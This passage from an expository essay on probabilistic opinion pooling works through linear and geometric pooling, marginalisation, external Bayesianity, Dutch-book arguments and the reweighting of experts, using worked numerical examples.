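Let w1 be the first member's contribution when p1 = 1. By additivity, two contributions at p1 = 1/2 add up to w1, so each is w1/2. The same reasoning gives a contribution of w1 × m/k at any fraction m/k. Probabilities are never negative, so by additivity a rise in p1 can never reduce the contribution. An irrational p1 lies between fractions arbitrarily close to it, so its contribution must be w1p1. (Without non-negativity, the additive equation also has highly irregular solutions.) The same holds for the other members, so D(p1, ..., pn) = w1p1 + ... + wnpn, with no negative weights.

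Finally, if all members are certain of the same world, the group must be certain of it too, so the weights sum to 1.

D is the same function for every profile, so the weights are fixed, which the earlier results about comparisons of likelihood did not guarantee.

Taking the median probability for each event can give inconsistent results, even though the rule seems reasonable for any single event. Suppose three members give three worlds the probabilities (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), (0.1, 0.6, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.1, 0.6). The median for every world is 0.3, so the medians add up to 0.9, not 1. The group could divide each median by 0.9, but its probability for each world would then depend on the members' opinions about the other worlds, which violates eventwise independence.

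The proof uses unanimity preservation only for profiles in which everybody is certain of the same world, and Dietrich and List point out that preserving this one kind of agreement is enough. Aczél, Wagner and McConway assumed that the group gives probability 0 to any event to which all members give 0. We need no condition about agreement if we assume from the start that the same function turns the members' probabilities into the group's for every event. The group must give the impossible event 0 and the certain event 1, so this function preserves unanimous certainty automatically.

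### Why two worlds are not enough

If the only worlds are "rain" and "no rain", every pooling function satisfies eventwise independence. A member's probability for rain determines their whole opinion, so there is nothing else for the group to take into account. Geometric pooling then meets both conditions of the theorem without being linear. If one member gives rain 0.5 and the other 0.9, the odds are 1 to 1 and 9 to 1. With equal weights the pooled odds are the geometric mean, 3 to 1, which makes the group's probability 0.75, whereas the linear pool gives 0.7. (To cover every profile, the rule needs a convention for the case where one member is certain of rain and another is certain of no rain. It could return 0.5.)

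The proof fails here because "x or y" is now the certain event, and there is no third world to take the rest of the probability. So the theorem gives no direct reason to average opinions about a single yes/no question. Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, compare pooling rules on such questions. For reports of 0.3 and 0.8, linear pooling gives 0.55, geometric pooling 0.57 and multiplicative pooling 0.63. They argue that theorems like this one describe the rules' formal properties but do not settle which rule is right for given reports. That depends on where the numbers came from. Averaging is correct, for instance, if each number is the probability of a yes under one of two equally likely readings of the question.

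With the marginalisation property, the theorem can also constrain the rule for yes/no questions. If the group must get the same probability for rain whether or not it distinguishes heavy rain from light, its rule for two worlds has to match its rule for three. The rule for three worlds is a weighted average, so the rule for two must be one as well.

### A fixed outside opinion

Christian Genest worked out what marginalisation allows on its own. Genest (1984), in *Pooling operators with the marginalization property*, shows that, without unanimity preservation, the pool must have the form

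P(A) = w1P1(A) + ... + wnPn(A) + (1 − w1 − ... − wn)Q(A),

where Q is a fixed distribution that does not depend on the members' opinions. Q might be a historical record that the panel always mixes in. Suppose it gives an event 0.2 and has a weight of 0.2, while the members share the other 0.8. If all of them give the event 0.7, the group's probability is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.6. At the extreme, Q gets all the weight and the members might as well not have been asked.

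Without unanimity preservation, the group can give an event some probability even when every member gives it 0. These amounts, rescaled, make up Q. Koliander and colleagues subtract them from the pool and rescale what remains. The result satisfies the conditions of the original theorem.

Genest's theorem allows some of the weights in this formula to be negative. Each weight can lie between −1 and 1, provided that no subset of them adds up to more than 1 or less than −1. With three worlds and a Q that gives each of them 1/3, the weights can be 0.6 for the first member, −0.2 for the second and 0.6 for Q. The lowest probability a world can get is then −0.2 + 0.6/3 = 0, when the second member is certain of it and the first rules it out. So the result is always a probability function, although the group becomes less confident of a world when the second member becomes more confident of it.

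The limit on negative weights tightens as the number of worlds grows, because Q has to make up the shortfall in every world separately from a limited amount of probability. With k worlds, the negative weights can total at most 1/(k − 1) in absolute value, which is a half for three worlds and a hundredth for 101. For probability densities, Koliander and colleagues prove that all the weights, including Q's, must be non-negative. If the pool must also preserve unanimity, Q drops out and no weight can be negative, even with only three worlds.

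### Agendas without "and" and "or"

The theorem assumes that the group assigns a probability to every event it can build from its worlds, but real committees rarely do. Dietrich and List (2017), in *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized. Part one*, give the example of experts who want the probabilities of a blizzard and of an interest-rate rise, but not the probability of "a blizzard or an interest-rate rise". The number of combinations also grows quickly. Two logically unconnected events generate 16 events, and five generate more than four billion.

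Dietrich and List therefore let the agenda, the set of events that get probabilities, be any set that contains the negation of each of its members. Whether eventwise independence still leads to linear pooling then depends on how the events are related and on which kinds of consensus the group has to respect.

Averaging is not required if each event on the agenda includes the next, as "warming of more than one degree" includes "warming of more than two degrees". Suppose one expert gives these events probabilities of 0.5 and 0.1, another gives them 0.9 and 0.5, and the panel applies the two-world geometric formula to each threshold separately. The panel gets 0.75 and 0.25, which are coherent. But if somebody asks about warming of between one and two degrees, the panel's numbers imply a probability of 0.5, although both experts give it 0.4.

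For other agendas with more than four events (not counting the impossible and the certain one), Dietrich and List show that linear pooling is the only option if the group also satisfies a condition they call consensus compatibility. Under this condition, if every member's stated probabilities are consistent with being privately certain of something, the group's probabilities must be consistent with being certain of it too. This applies even to unconnected events such as a blizzard, an interest-rate rise and a change of government. If each member's probabilities for these three events add up to 1, each member could be certain that exactly one of them will happen, so the group's probabilities must also add up to 1. This makes the pooling function additive, and the rest of the proof is the same as before.

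This result requires a demanding condition. Members who give each of the three events a probability of 1/3 may well think the events are unrelated, which makes the chance that exactly one happens only 4/9. The group must still respect the certainty that exactly one will happen, even though no member holds it. Dietrich and List defend this as a precaution, but they find it less compelling than the requirement to respect certainty about events on the agenda. Weaker conditions are enough if the events are logically connected. The three climate questions from the introduction qualify, although the agenda contains no "and" or "or", because only one combination of their answers is contradictory and any two answers in it are compatible. *Consensus in Motion* (2025) adapts the theorem for such agendas to groups that learn step by step.

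When the members can answer only yes or no, similar conditions lead to dictatorship. Suppose three people judge the climate questions as follows.

| Member | Threshold passed? | Passing it causes ice-free summers? | Summers ice-free? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority's answers are inconsistent even though each member's are consistent. Counting yes as 1 and no as 0, the equally weighted averages are 2/3, 2/3 and 1/3, which are coherent as probabilities but are not yes/no answers. If the group's answer must be both a weighted average and either 0 or 1, one member must have a weight of 1, because any member with a weight strictly between 0 and 1 could disagree with all the others and produce a fraction. Dietrich and List show that the same kinds of conditions therefore give linear pooling for probabilities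 and dictatorship for yes/no judgements.

Dietrich and List apply the contrast to Arrow's theorem, which says roughly that no rule for combining rankings of three or more options can meet a few modest conditions unless it is a dictatorship. If people instead give probabilities to claims such as "this policy is better than that one", the group can average them. They note that this approach may be useful only in special contexts. If the probabilities are degrees of belief, there has to be a correct ranking for people to be unsure about.

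### Reasons to treat each event separately

Hardly anybody objects to unanimity preservation in settings where averaging is an option, so the theorem makes the choice to average depend on whether one accepts eventwise independence. *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree* (2017) lists the theorem among the arguments for preferring linear to geometric pooling. But Elkin and Pettigrew describe the usual conditions on pooling as a wish list rather than a coherent set of demands, so eventwise independence needs its own defence.

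One defence appeals to the democratic idea that a group's view on an issue should depend only on its members' views on that issue, just as the result of one referendum should not depend on how people voted in another. This procedural defence carries less weight if the group wants the most accurate probability, since opinions about one issue are often evidence about another.

Linear pooling also has a practical advantage, because the group can deal with each event separately. The climate panel can pool its probabilities for greenhouse gas concentrations in the morning and for sea ice in the afternoon, and the results will be consistent. Under geometric pooling, the panel would first have to agree on a list of worlds and collect every member's probability for each of them. With ten yes/no questions that can have any combination of answers, there are 1,024 worlds.

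Dietrich and List's other practical argument is that whoever sets the agenda might try to manipulate the group's probability for one event by adding or removing others. In the weather example, a chair who favours geometric pooling and wants a higher probability of snow can put hail on the agenda, which raises the group's probability from 0.40 to 0.47. A chair who wants a lower one can split snow into wet and dry. If the first forecaster divides her 0.3 into 0.27 for wet snow and 0.03 for dry, and the second divides his 0.5 into 0.05 and 0.45, the group's probability of snow falls to 0.28, which is lower than either forecaster's. Linear pooling gives 0.4 in every case.

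A panel could stop the chair from cheating by fixing the list of worlds in advance, but the result would still depend on a list that somebody chose, usually for reasons unrelated to snow. This dependence seems more worrying than deliberate manipulation, because it affects honest panels too.

### Snow or wind

Eventwise independence is easiest to accept for simple events. Dietrich and List find it implausible for composite events such as "snow or wind", because the group seems to have no reason to ignore its members' separate opinions about snow and wind when it judges whether at least one will occur.

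Suppose an airport will close if there is snow or strong wind. A snow specialist gives snow 0.6 and wind 0.1, a wind specialist gives snow 0.1 and wind 0.6, and both treat the two as unrelated. Each then gives "snow or wind" a probability of 1 − 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.64. If the group trusts each specialist in their own field, it should give both snow and wind 0.6, which makes the probability of closure 1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.84. But eventwise independence and unanimity preservation together require the group to give 0.64, as it would if the specialists had agreed about everything. Their agreement about the airport resembles the spurious unanimity that Mongin found in preferences, because they reach the same conclusion for different reasons.

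Dietrich and List (2017), in *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized. Part two*, respond by applying eventwise independence only to certain basic events, which they call premises. The group first pools opinions about the premises, then calculates the probabilities of composite events from the pooled results and an estimate of how the premises are correlated. If the premises are snow and wind, the group has to respect consensus only about those two, so the 0.84 for the airport is allowed.

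Even if eventwise independence is required only for the premises, it forces a weighted average when combined with a suitable consensus condition, provided the premises are logically connected in certain ways. The weights must then be the same for every premise, but the pooled probabilities of composite events need not be weighted averages. So the objection shows that linear pooling is hard to justify for every event at once, but the case for averaging opinions about the basic events remains.

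It is also unclear which events are basic. Dietrich and List concede that no purely formal test can decide this. They suggest counting an event as basic if a suitable language can express it in a simple sentence, one not built from others with words like "or". But the simple sentence "there will be precipitation" describes much the same event as the compound sentence "there will be rain, snow or hail".

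### An expert who believes in extraterrestrials

Kyburg and Pittarelli (2013), in *Some Problems for Convex Bayesians*, which first appeared in 1992, reject the marginalisation property itself. They imagine a Mr. X who wants to know whether former US president Richard Nixon legally resides in New Jersey or California. He asks two political science professors he does not know. Because he suspects that many professors are eccentric, he also asks whether Nixon is an extraterrestrial, and plans to disregard anyone who thinks this possible. The professors reply as follows.

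| | Professor P | Professor Q |
|---|---|---|
| Extraterrestrial, New Jersey | 0 | 0.9 |
| Extraterrestrial, California | 0 | 0.1 |
| Not extraterrestrial, New Jersey | 0.85 | 0 |
| Not extraterrestrial, California | 0.15 | 0 |

Given the full replies, Mr. X should give P a weight of 1 and Q a weight of 0, so his probability for New Jersey is 0.85. If he had merged the worlds first, he would have seen only the probabilities 0.85 and 0.9 for New Jersey. Equal weights would then have been sensible, and the answer would have been 0.875. The difference is small only because the professors agree about Nixon's home. If Q had given New Jersey 0.1, merging first would have changed the answer from 0.85 to 0.475.

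Kyburg and Pittarelli conclude that a rule with the marginalisation property wastes information, because the full opinions contain more than the merged ones, and some of that extra information may bear on how far to trust each expert. They admit in passing that people who believe in extraterrestrials on Earth might be unusually good at keeping track of celebrities they suspect, so even in this example one has to judge what the odd opinion implies about an expert's reliability.

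A defender of linear pooling can reply that Mr. X used the extraterrestrial question only to test the professors. He could set the weights by the test and then pool just their opinions about Nixon's home. Those weights would be the same whether or not he kept the other worlds in view, so the order would no longer matter. But this works only if the test answers stay outside the pooling rule. If they are part of the profile, the weights depend on the profile, and the rule is not linear.

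How damaging this is depends on the group's purpose. A committee that has to represent its members has reason not to disregard a member's opinion about residence because of that member's opinion about extraterrestrials, and a chair who could do so would have another way to manipulate the result. Mr. X represents nobody and wants the best estimate, so he would be foolish to ignore what he has learned about Q.

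*Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) reports that the statistician Dennis Lindley, as well as Genest and Zidek, criticised judging pools by such consistency conditions, arguing that a pooled distribution is nobody's belief and need not behave like one. This counts against the idea that a group must be consistent because a rational person would be. It does not answer the argument from manipulation, because even if a panel has no beliefs of its own, its members can object to a chair who changes the probability of snow by mentioning hail.

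## Whether averaging and learning can be done in either order

Groups often learn something after pooling their opinions. Suppose two polling experts, Ann and Nate, forecast an election, and their forecasts get equal weight. E is the event that turnout is high, and A is the event that the opposition wins.

| | Ann | Nate | Linear pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| A and E | 0.72 | 0.02 | 0.37 |
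| A given E | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.74 |

Both then learn that turnout was high. If the group conditionalises its pooled opinion, its probability for A becomes 0.37/0.5 = 0.74. If Ann and Nate each conditionalise before pooling, their probabilities for A become 0.9 and 0.1, which average to 0.5.

The results differ because Ann contributes 0.4 of the pool's 0.5 for E, and Nate only 0.1. When the group discards the worlds outside E, four fifths of what remains comes from Ann. For two members with weights w1 and w2, the result of pooling first minus the result of updating first is

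w1w2 × [P1(E) − P2(E)] × [P1(A given E) − P2(A given E)] / P(E),

where P is the pool. Here this is 0.25 × 0.6 × 0.8/0.5 = 0.24. The order therefore makes no difference only if one member has all the weight, the members agree about E, or they agree about A given E. With more members, the gap is the weighted covariance between their probabilities for E and for A given E, divided by P(E), so disagreements can also happen to cancel out.

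### Shared events and shared likelihoods

A pooling function is externally Bayesian if updating every member on shared evidence and then pooling always gives the same result as pooling and then updating the group. The statistician Albert Madansky proposed the condition in *Externally Bayesian Groups* (1964). He wanted the group's decisions to look to an outsider like those of a single Bayesian, someone who revises probabilities by conditionalisation. For a pooling function F and evidence in the form of an event E, the condition is

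F(P1 given E, ..., Pn given E) = F(P1, ..., Pn) given E,

for every profile in which all members give E a positive probability.

Sometimes a group receives evidence to which it has assigned no probability. *A theory of Bayesian groups* (Dietrich, 2019) gives the example of a group that has probabilities only for kinds of weather and then hears a radio forecast of rain. The group can still update if it has a likelihood function L, where L(x) is the probability of hearing that forecast if x is the true world. It multiplies the probability of each world x by L(x) and rescales the results to sum to 1. If the radio forecasts rain before 90% of wet days and 20% of dry ones, someone who gave rain a probability of 0.5 raises it to 0.45/(0.45 + 0.10), or about 0.82.

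Learning an event is the special case in which L is 1 inside the event and 0 outside it, so external Bayesianity for all likelihoods is a stronger condition than external Bayesianity for events. Some writers use the name only for the likelihood version, as *Composite Bayesian inference* (2015) does.

Wagner's *Jeffrey conditioning and external Bayesianity* (2010) connects the condition with Jeffrey conditioning, which updates on evidence that changes an event's probability without making it certain. Two people then learn the same thing if the evidence multiplies their odds by the same factor, even if they end up with different probabilities. Evidence that triples the odds of rain moves one person from 0.5 to 0.75 and another from 0.2 to about 0.43. If the second person also moved to 0.75, their odds would have risen twelvefold, so the two would have learned different things.

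### Turning the gap into a sure loss

Suppose Ann and Nate's group bets at its pooled probabilities. Before the election, it buys a ticket for 0.74 that pays 1 if A happens, with the sale cancelled if E does not happen. It also buys a ticket for 0.06 that pays 0.12 if E happens, which is a fair price because its probability for E is 0.5. If E happens, the group averages its members' updated opinions and sells the first ticket back for 0.5.

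| | E happens | E does not happen |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket on A, bought at 0.74 and sold at 0.5 | −0.24 | 0 |
| Ticket on E | +0.06 | −0.06 |
| Total | −0.18 | −0.06 |

The group loses either way, although it considered every price fair when it traded. A set of bets like this is called a Dutch book. Neither Ann nor Nate would lose this way if they traded alone, because each would price the ticket on A the same before and after learning E.

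*Groupthink* (Russell, Hawthorne and Buchak, 2014) describes a similar trap for the board of Acme. Half the board gives an anvil factory a 2/3 chance of success and a balloon factory 1/3. The other half reverses these numbers, and every member considers the two outcomes independent. A stockbroker offers a bet that costs $20,000 and pays $37,000 if exactly one factory succeeds. Every member gives this a probability of 5/9, which makes the bet worth about $20,560, so the board accepts.

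A year later the anvil factory fails, and the first bet will pay only if the balloon factory succeeds. The stockbroker offers a second bet, which costs $18,000 and pays $37,000 if the balloon factory fails. The members' probabilities that it will fail are still 1/3 and 2/3, so the average is 1/2 and the board accepts again. The board has paid $38,000 for the two bets and will receive $37,000 whether the balloon factory succeeds or fails. If the anvil factory had succeeded, the stockbroker would have offered the opposite second bet, with the same result. She could have announced the whole plan in advance.

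A board that conditionalised its original pool would have avoided this outcome. Its probability that the balloon factory fails, given that the anvil factory has failed, is 4/9, which makes the second bet worth only about $16,440.

### The argument that groups should conditionalise

Russell, Hawthorne and Buchak's argument has the following steps.

1. A group whose members have the same values acts on a single probability function, which a pooling function calculates from their current opinions.
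2. Each member responds to shared evidence by conditionalisation.
3. The group uses the same pooling function before and after it learns something.
4. If updating and pooling in different orders can give different results, the group will sometimes revise its opinion in a way that is not conditionalisation.
5. A bookmaker who knows how the group will do this can offer it a Dutch book.
6. A group should not have a policy that exposes it to a sure loss.

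They conclude that the pooling function must be externally Bayesian, at least for events. Step 4 follows from the steps before it, and step 5 applies a standard argument about individuals to groups. The objections are mainly to the assumption that only current opinions count and to the idea that a group must protect itself from Dutch books as a person should.

### What a group must give up

The conclusion rules out more than linear pooling. Suppose all members give A probability 0. Learning that A has not happened then changes nobody's opinion, so it must not change the group's either, which means the group must already have given A probability 0. If the group's rule also satisfies eventwise independence and there are at least three worlds, then by the theorem of Aczél, Wagner and McConway the rule is a linear pool, which is externally Bayesian only if one member has all the weight.

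Genest had published this conflict in 1984. Eventwise independence is equivalent to the marginalisation property, so when there are three or more worlds, a pooling rule can satisfy both marginalisation and external Bayesianity only if it is a dictatorship, which adopts one member's opinion and ignores the rest. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* reports that no rule can satisfy both conditions, but dictatorships do. When there are only two worlds, so do some other rules, such as geometric pooling.

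Philosophers who debate what you should believe when an equally reliable person disagrees with you often discuss one claim at a time and assume that only the two people's probabilities for that claim matter. Russell and colleagues conclude that anyone who also wants averaging and learning to give the same result in either order has to consider the whole subject on which the two people disagree.

Giving up eventwise independence does not remove all the conflicts. Russell and colleagues prove that no rule can be externally Bayesian for events and also satisfy three further conditions. Anonymity requires that swapping the members' opinions makes no difference, and neutrality requires the rule to treat all worlds alike. The third condition is that if all members give an event the same probability, the group does too. The following example proves the two-member case.

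| World | Member 1 | Member 2 | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1/7 | 4/7 | 5/14 |
| y | 4/7 | 1/7 | 5/14 |
| z | 2/7 | 2/7 | 2/7 |

Both members give z a probability of 2/7, so the group must too. Swapping the members and also swapping x and y leaves the profile unchanged, so the group must give x and y the same probability, 5/14 each. When everyone learns that x is false, the members' probabilities become 2/3 and 1/3 for y, and 1/3 and 2/3 for z. Swapping the members and also swapping y and z leaves this new profile unchanged, so the group must now give y a probability of 1/2. But conditionalising the group's earlier opinion gives y a probability of (5/14)/(5/14 + 4/14) = 5/9.

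For two people, the conflict remains even without neutrality. Once everyone learns that the true world is either x or y, only each member's odds between x and y matter, so an externally Bayesian group's odds between x and y must depend only on the members' odds between them. Russell and colleagues show that if the group also satisfies anonymity and respects agreed probabilities, it must average the members' odds whenever both members consider the same world at least as likely as the other.

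This cannot work for three worlds at once. Suppose one member's probabilities for x, y and z are in the ratio 1:2:8, and the other's are in the ratio 1:4:8. Averaging their ratios makes y three times as likely as x, and z three times as likely as y, so z should be nine times as likely as x. But both members consider z eight times as likely as x, so averaging that ratio directly gives eight.

A group of two that is externally Bayesian and treats its members equally will thus sometimes give an event a different probability from the one they both give it. This loss of agreement about single events follows from combining the two properties and is not peculiar to geometric pooling.

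### Why geometric pooling passes

When every member updates on the same likelihood L, the geometric formula becomes

c × [P1(x)L(x)]^w1 × ... × [Pn(x)L(x)]^wn = c × L(x) × P1(x)^w1 × ... × Pn(x)^wn,

because the weights sum to 1. (The members' own rescaling constants are absorbed into c.) The right-hand side is also the result of pooling first and then updating the group.

The geometric means of Ann's and Nate's probabilities are √(0.72 × 0.02) = 0.12 for "A and E" and √(0.08 × 0.18) = 0.12 for "E without A". The group therefore gives A a probability of 0.5 after learning E. If Ann and Nate learn E first, their probabilities for A become 0.9 and 0.1, and pooling these the same way also gives 0.5.

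For Acme's board, the geometric pool gives each of the four combinations of success and failure a probability of 1/4. The first bet is then worth only $18,500, so the board avoids the sure loss by turning it down, even though every member wants to accept it.

If the evidence is an event, L is always 0 or 1, so raising it to a positive power does not change it. The weights then do not have to sum to 1, so multiplicative pooling also passes the test for events. It fails for likelihoods because it counts the shared evidence once for each member. If two people who each give rain a probability of 0.5 hear the same radio forecast and move to 0.82, multiplicative pooling then gives about 0.95. Pooling first and then updating gives 0.82.

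Genest (1984) proves in *A Characterization Theorem for Externally Bayesian Groups* that, under certain regularity conditions, geometric pooling is the only externally Bayesian formula. *Composite Bayesian inference* gives a simple version, which assumes that the group's probability for a world depends only on that world and the members' probabilities for it. As Russell and colleagues explain, Genest's condition applies before the final rescaling, so it is much weaker than eventwise independence.

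Genest, McConway and Schervish (1986), in *Characterization of Externally Bayesian Pooling Operators*, describe all externally Bayesian formulas and find conditions under which the group's density is proportional to a geometric average. Dietrich points out that if every member must give every world a positive probability, the geometric weights can vary with the profile in certain systematic ways. For instance, they could depend on the ratios between members' odds, which stay the same when shared evidence multiplies everyone's odds by the same factor.

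Russell and colleagues prove a similar theorem that assumes only the version for events, together with neutrality and continuity. Continuity means that small changes in the members' opinions never make the group's opinion jump. By the argument about odds, some function G turns the members' odds between any two worlds into the group's odds, and neutrality makes G the same for every pair. The odds of x to z are the odds of x to y times the odds of y to z, so G must satisfy

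G(r1s1, ..., rnsn) = G(r1, ..., rn) × G(s1, ..., sn).

Taking logarithms turns this into the additive equation from the proof about linear pooling. A continuous solution must be linear in the logarithms, so G has the form r1^w1 × ... × rn^wn, which is the geometric formula. If the group must also preserve complete agreement among its members, the weights sum to 1.

Continuity is needed here to exclude rules under which the group almost ignores its members. For example, a group could choose a probability function in advance, delete only the worlds that every member considers impossible, and rescale. This rule is externally Bayesian for events, but the group's probabilities jump when the only member who still considers a world possible lowers its probability to 0. The rule is not externally Bayesian for likelihoods, because the group ignores any evidence that changes the members' probabilities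 without ruling out a world.

### Six kinds of Bayesian group

Dietrich studies how these results depend on the form of the evidence and who receives it, by finding the rules that satisfy each of six conditions. He assumes that at least one world has a positive probability for every member, and that the group considers all worlds equally likely if every member does. The results also assume continuity, except for likelihoods that only one member learns and for conditions that no rule satisfies. The geometric rules in the table use the formula above with non-negative weights, which need not sum to 1 unless stated.

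| Form of the evidence | Everyone learns it | One member learns it | Any subgroup may learn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events | Geometric, at least one weight positive | Geometric, all weights positive | Geometric, all weights positive |
| Likelihoods | Geometric, weights sum to 1 | Multiplicative | No rule |

The result for events that everyone learns corrects the theorem of Russell and colleagues by excluding the rule that gives every member a weight of 0. Under that rule, the group considers all worlds equally likely no matter what its members believe, so it cannot learn anything.

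For likelihoods, the weights in the table follow from counting powers of L. If everyone learns L, the product for each world is multiplied by L raised to the sum of the weights, so the weights must sum to 1. If only one member learns L, that member's weight must be 1, and since this could be any member, every weight must be 1. No weights meet both requirements, so no rule works for every subgroup. Dietrich thinks this impossibility matters less if the group can assign probabilities to everything it might learn, including radio forecasts, because all evidence then takes the form of events.

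Standard averaging does not appear in the table. Dietrich calls its failure "a death penalty for the averaging rule", if one accepts conditionalisation as the right way to learn. Geometric pooling has limits too. Dietrich proves that if a group also wants to handle profiles in which every world is considered impossible by at least one member, only a dictatorship can respond properly to shared likelihoods.

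### Letting the weights change

A defender of averaging can reply that the problem lies in keeping the weights fixed. Conditionalising a linear pool on E gives

P(A given E) = [w1P1(E)P1(A given E) + ... + wnPn(E)Pn(A given E)] / [w1P1(E) + ... + wnPn(E)].

This is a weighted average of the members' updated opinions. Member i's new weight is

wi × Pi(E) / [w1P1(E) + ... + wnPn(E)].

Ann's weight rises from 0.5 to 0.8 and Nate's falls to 0.2. Averaging their updated opinions with these weights gives 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. This is the same probability as conditionalising the pool gives, so the bookmaker can no longer buy the ticket back at 0.5.

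In *On the accuracy of group credences*, Pettigrew (2016) attributes this reweighting to the decision theorist Howard Raiffa and uses it to defend linear pooling. He considers four claims that usually cannot all be true: individuals should conditionalise, groups should conditionalise, group opinions should be weighted averages of individual opinions, and new evidence should not change the weights. He accepts the first three because he thinks they make opinions more accurate, and he rejects the fourth.

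The change in weights follows from Bayes' theorem if the weights are probabilities in the two-stage lottery described earlier, which is one reason to consider it principled. Suppose the group thinks that one member's distribution is right, and each member's weight is the probability that theirs is the one. E had a probability of 0.8 if Ann's distribution is right and only 0.2 if Nate's is, so learning E should multiply the ratio of Ann's weight to Nate's by four. On this reading, Pettigrew is right that the new weights reward Ann for expecting what happened.

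The philosopher Julia Staffel uses the example of Ann and Nate to object that the shift is too large. Because they have been equally accurate throughout long careers, she argues, a single forecast should not make Ann's weight four times Nate's. Pettigrew agrees that this is counterintuitive but points out that one more forecast can reverse it. If Nate gives the next event a probability of 0.8, Ann gives it 0.2, and it happens, their weights return to 0.5 each.

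He also compares the case to a trick coin that lands heads either 20% or 80% of the time. After 500 heads and 500 tails, someone who started with a probability of 0.5 for each bias is back at 0.5. One more head then raises the probability of the 80% bias to 0.8. This shift is as large as Ann's, even though it follows a long run of evidence.

The comparison shows that a large shift can be rational, but with the coin we know that exactly one of two hypotheses is true. Nobody has to believe that either Ann's or Nate's entire probability function is correct. This difference matters a great deal in the long run, because each outcome multiplies the ratio of the two weights by the ratio of the probabilities that Ann and Nate gave it. The logarithm of the total change in the ratio is therefore the difference between their total log scores. If Ann's score is better by just 0.01 per forecast on average,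 1,000 forecasts multiply her weight relative to Nate's by about 22,000. She then has almost all the weight in the pool, although the two forecasters are nearly equally good.

Concentrating the weights like this makes sense if the group is looking for the one correct model. It makes less sense if the weights are meant to express general competence, and no sense if they are equal because every member deserves an equal say. Pettigrew does not commit to any meaning for the weights, and claims only that some set of weights must produce the group's opinion at each time.

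Reweighting also gives up the assumption in *Groupthink* that a group's opinion depends only on what its members currently think. Suppose a second committee with the same two members first meets after the election and starts with equal weights. It gives A a probability of 0.5, while the original committee gives A 0.74, although the members' current opinions are the same. A group that reweights must therefore record how probable each member thought the evidence was before it arrived. It must also decide when the members had equal weights.

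A group could instead pool its members' opinions once, then conditionalise the result on later shared evidence without consulting them again. Russell and colleagues note that this avoids some of the problems. But the group needs a probability for everything it might learn, and it cannot easily adjust when a member later finds a mistake in their reasoning.

### Whether a group must behave like one Bayesian

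Lindley, Genest and Zidek object to consistency conditions on the grounds that a pooled distribution is nobody's belief. Their objection also applies here, and it is persuasive when the pool is only a summary. A newspaper that publishes the average of several election forecasts every week need not make this week's average follow from last week's by conditionalisation, because readers only need to know that each average summarises current opinion.

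The reply does not help Acme's board, which loses $1,000 whether or not the pool is anybody's belief. The board could refuse the stockbroker's second bet because it remembers the first, but it would then no longer be acting on its current pooled probabilities. A policymaker who uses a panel's reports has a similar problem. After the first report, she may plan for a 74% chance that the opposition wins if turnout is high. Turnout may then be high and the second report give a 50% chance, although nothing else has happened.

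She could treat the members' probabilities as evidence and form her own opinion from them, which is called the supra-Bayesian approach. Dietrich objects that this produces an outsider's opinion rather than the group's, and that it violates all six of his conditions.

Another reply is to reject conditionalisation. Pettigrew and Dietrich both mention the philosopher Hannes Leitgeb, who combines averaging with a different way of learning called imaging. In one version, a person who learns E spreads the probability of all the worlds outside E evenly over the worlds inside. Each world in E gains a fixed share of that probability, so the order of averaging and learning makes no difference.

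Suppose E contains just two worlds, one where A happens and one where it does not. Ann's probability for A then becomes 0.72 + 0.1 = 0.82, Nate's becomes 0.02 + 0.4 = 0.42, and the average is 0.62. Updating the pool in the same way also gives 0.37 + 0.25 = 0.62. But keeping the weights fixed in this way seems to have a serious drawback. Nate thought A had only a 10% chance if turnout was high, yet after learning only that turnout was high, he gives it 42%.

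### Weaker conditions

Averaging and conditionalising can be done in either order if all members gave the evidence the same probability, because the reweighting formula then leaves the weights unchanged. *Consensus in Motion* builds on this by restricting what a group learns to its common ground, a set of claims to which every member gives the same positive probability. The set must include the conjunction of any claims in it.

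In its example, three people all give 0.7 to the claim that an ageing population is straining health care and pensions. They give 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3 to the conjunction of this claim with the claim that new immigration policies are necessary. When they learn that the first claim is true, their probabilities for the second become about 0.86, 0.71 and 0.43, which average 0.67. If they instead average first, with equal weights, the conjunction gets 0.467, and conditionalising on the first claim gives 0.467/0.7, also 0.67. Because the common ground includes conjunctions, the members still agree about the rest of it after learning one claim, and the group can go on learning in the same way.

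Agreement of this kind is plausible for coin tosses, random draws and tests with well-known error rates. Ann and Nate's case is harder, because the news about turnout is also evidence about which of them understands the electorate.

Yang thinks it is unreasonable to require the same result in either order in cases like the following. Suppose Alice gives a probability of 0.9 to no outbreak of a disease, 0.1 to a mild outbreak and 0 to a severe one, while Bob is certain of a severe outbreak. They then learn that there is an outbreak. Alice becomes certain that it is mild and Bob remains certain that it is severe, so averaging their updated opinions with equal weights gives "mild" a probability of 1/2. Averaging their original opinions first and then conditionalising on an outbreak gives "mild" a probability of 0.05/0.55 = 1/11.

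Yang sees no fault in the two answers differing, because a decision-maker who sees only the updated opinions cannot know that Alice was surprised by the outbreak. This argument is convincing if different people do the pooling before and after the news, or if the earlier opinions are lost. But it does not justify a return to equal weights by somebody who has already seen Alice's original opinion.

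Yang therefore weakens the requirement, so that the order must make no difference when all experts gave the evidence the same probability, but may matter otherwise. He proves that, with at least four worlds and the conditions of unanimity and monotonicity described earlier, this weaker requirement holds exactly when the decision-maker uses linear pooling with fixed weights. If the order must make no difference for any evidence, the only rules that qualify are dictatorships, which give one expert all the weight.

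The proof starts with the case where all experts give E the same probability α. Each expert's expected utility for a bet is then a weighted average of its expected utilities given E and given not-E, with weights α and 1 − α. Under the weaker requirement, the decision-maker's valuation must split with the same weights. Since the experts' expected utilities given E and given not-E can vary freely, the valuation must be linear in them.

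Yang doubts that even this requirement is always reasonable. Suppose Alice and Bob both expect a medical test to come out positive or negative with equal probability. After seeing the result, Alice gives the patient a 0.9 chance of being healthy, and Bob gives a 0.8 chance. Someone who sees only these numbers can't tell whether the result was good or bad news, or whether a different result would have changed either expert's mind. A cautious decision-maker with only the updated opinions might therefore value a bet less than someone who also knows what the experts would have thought after the other result.

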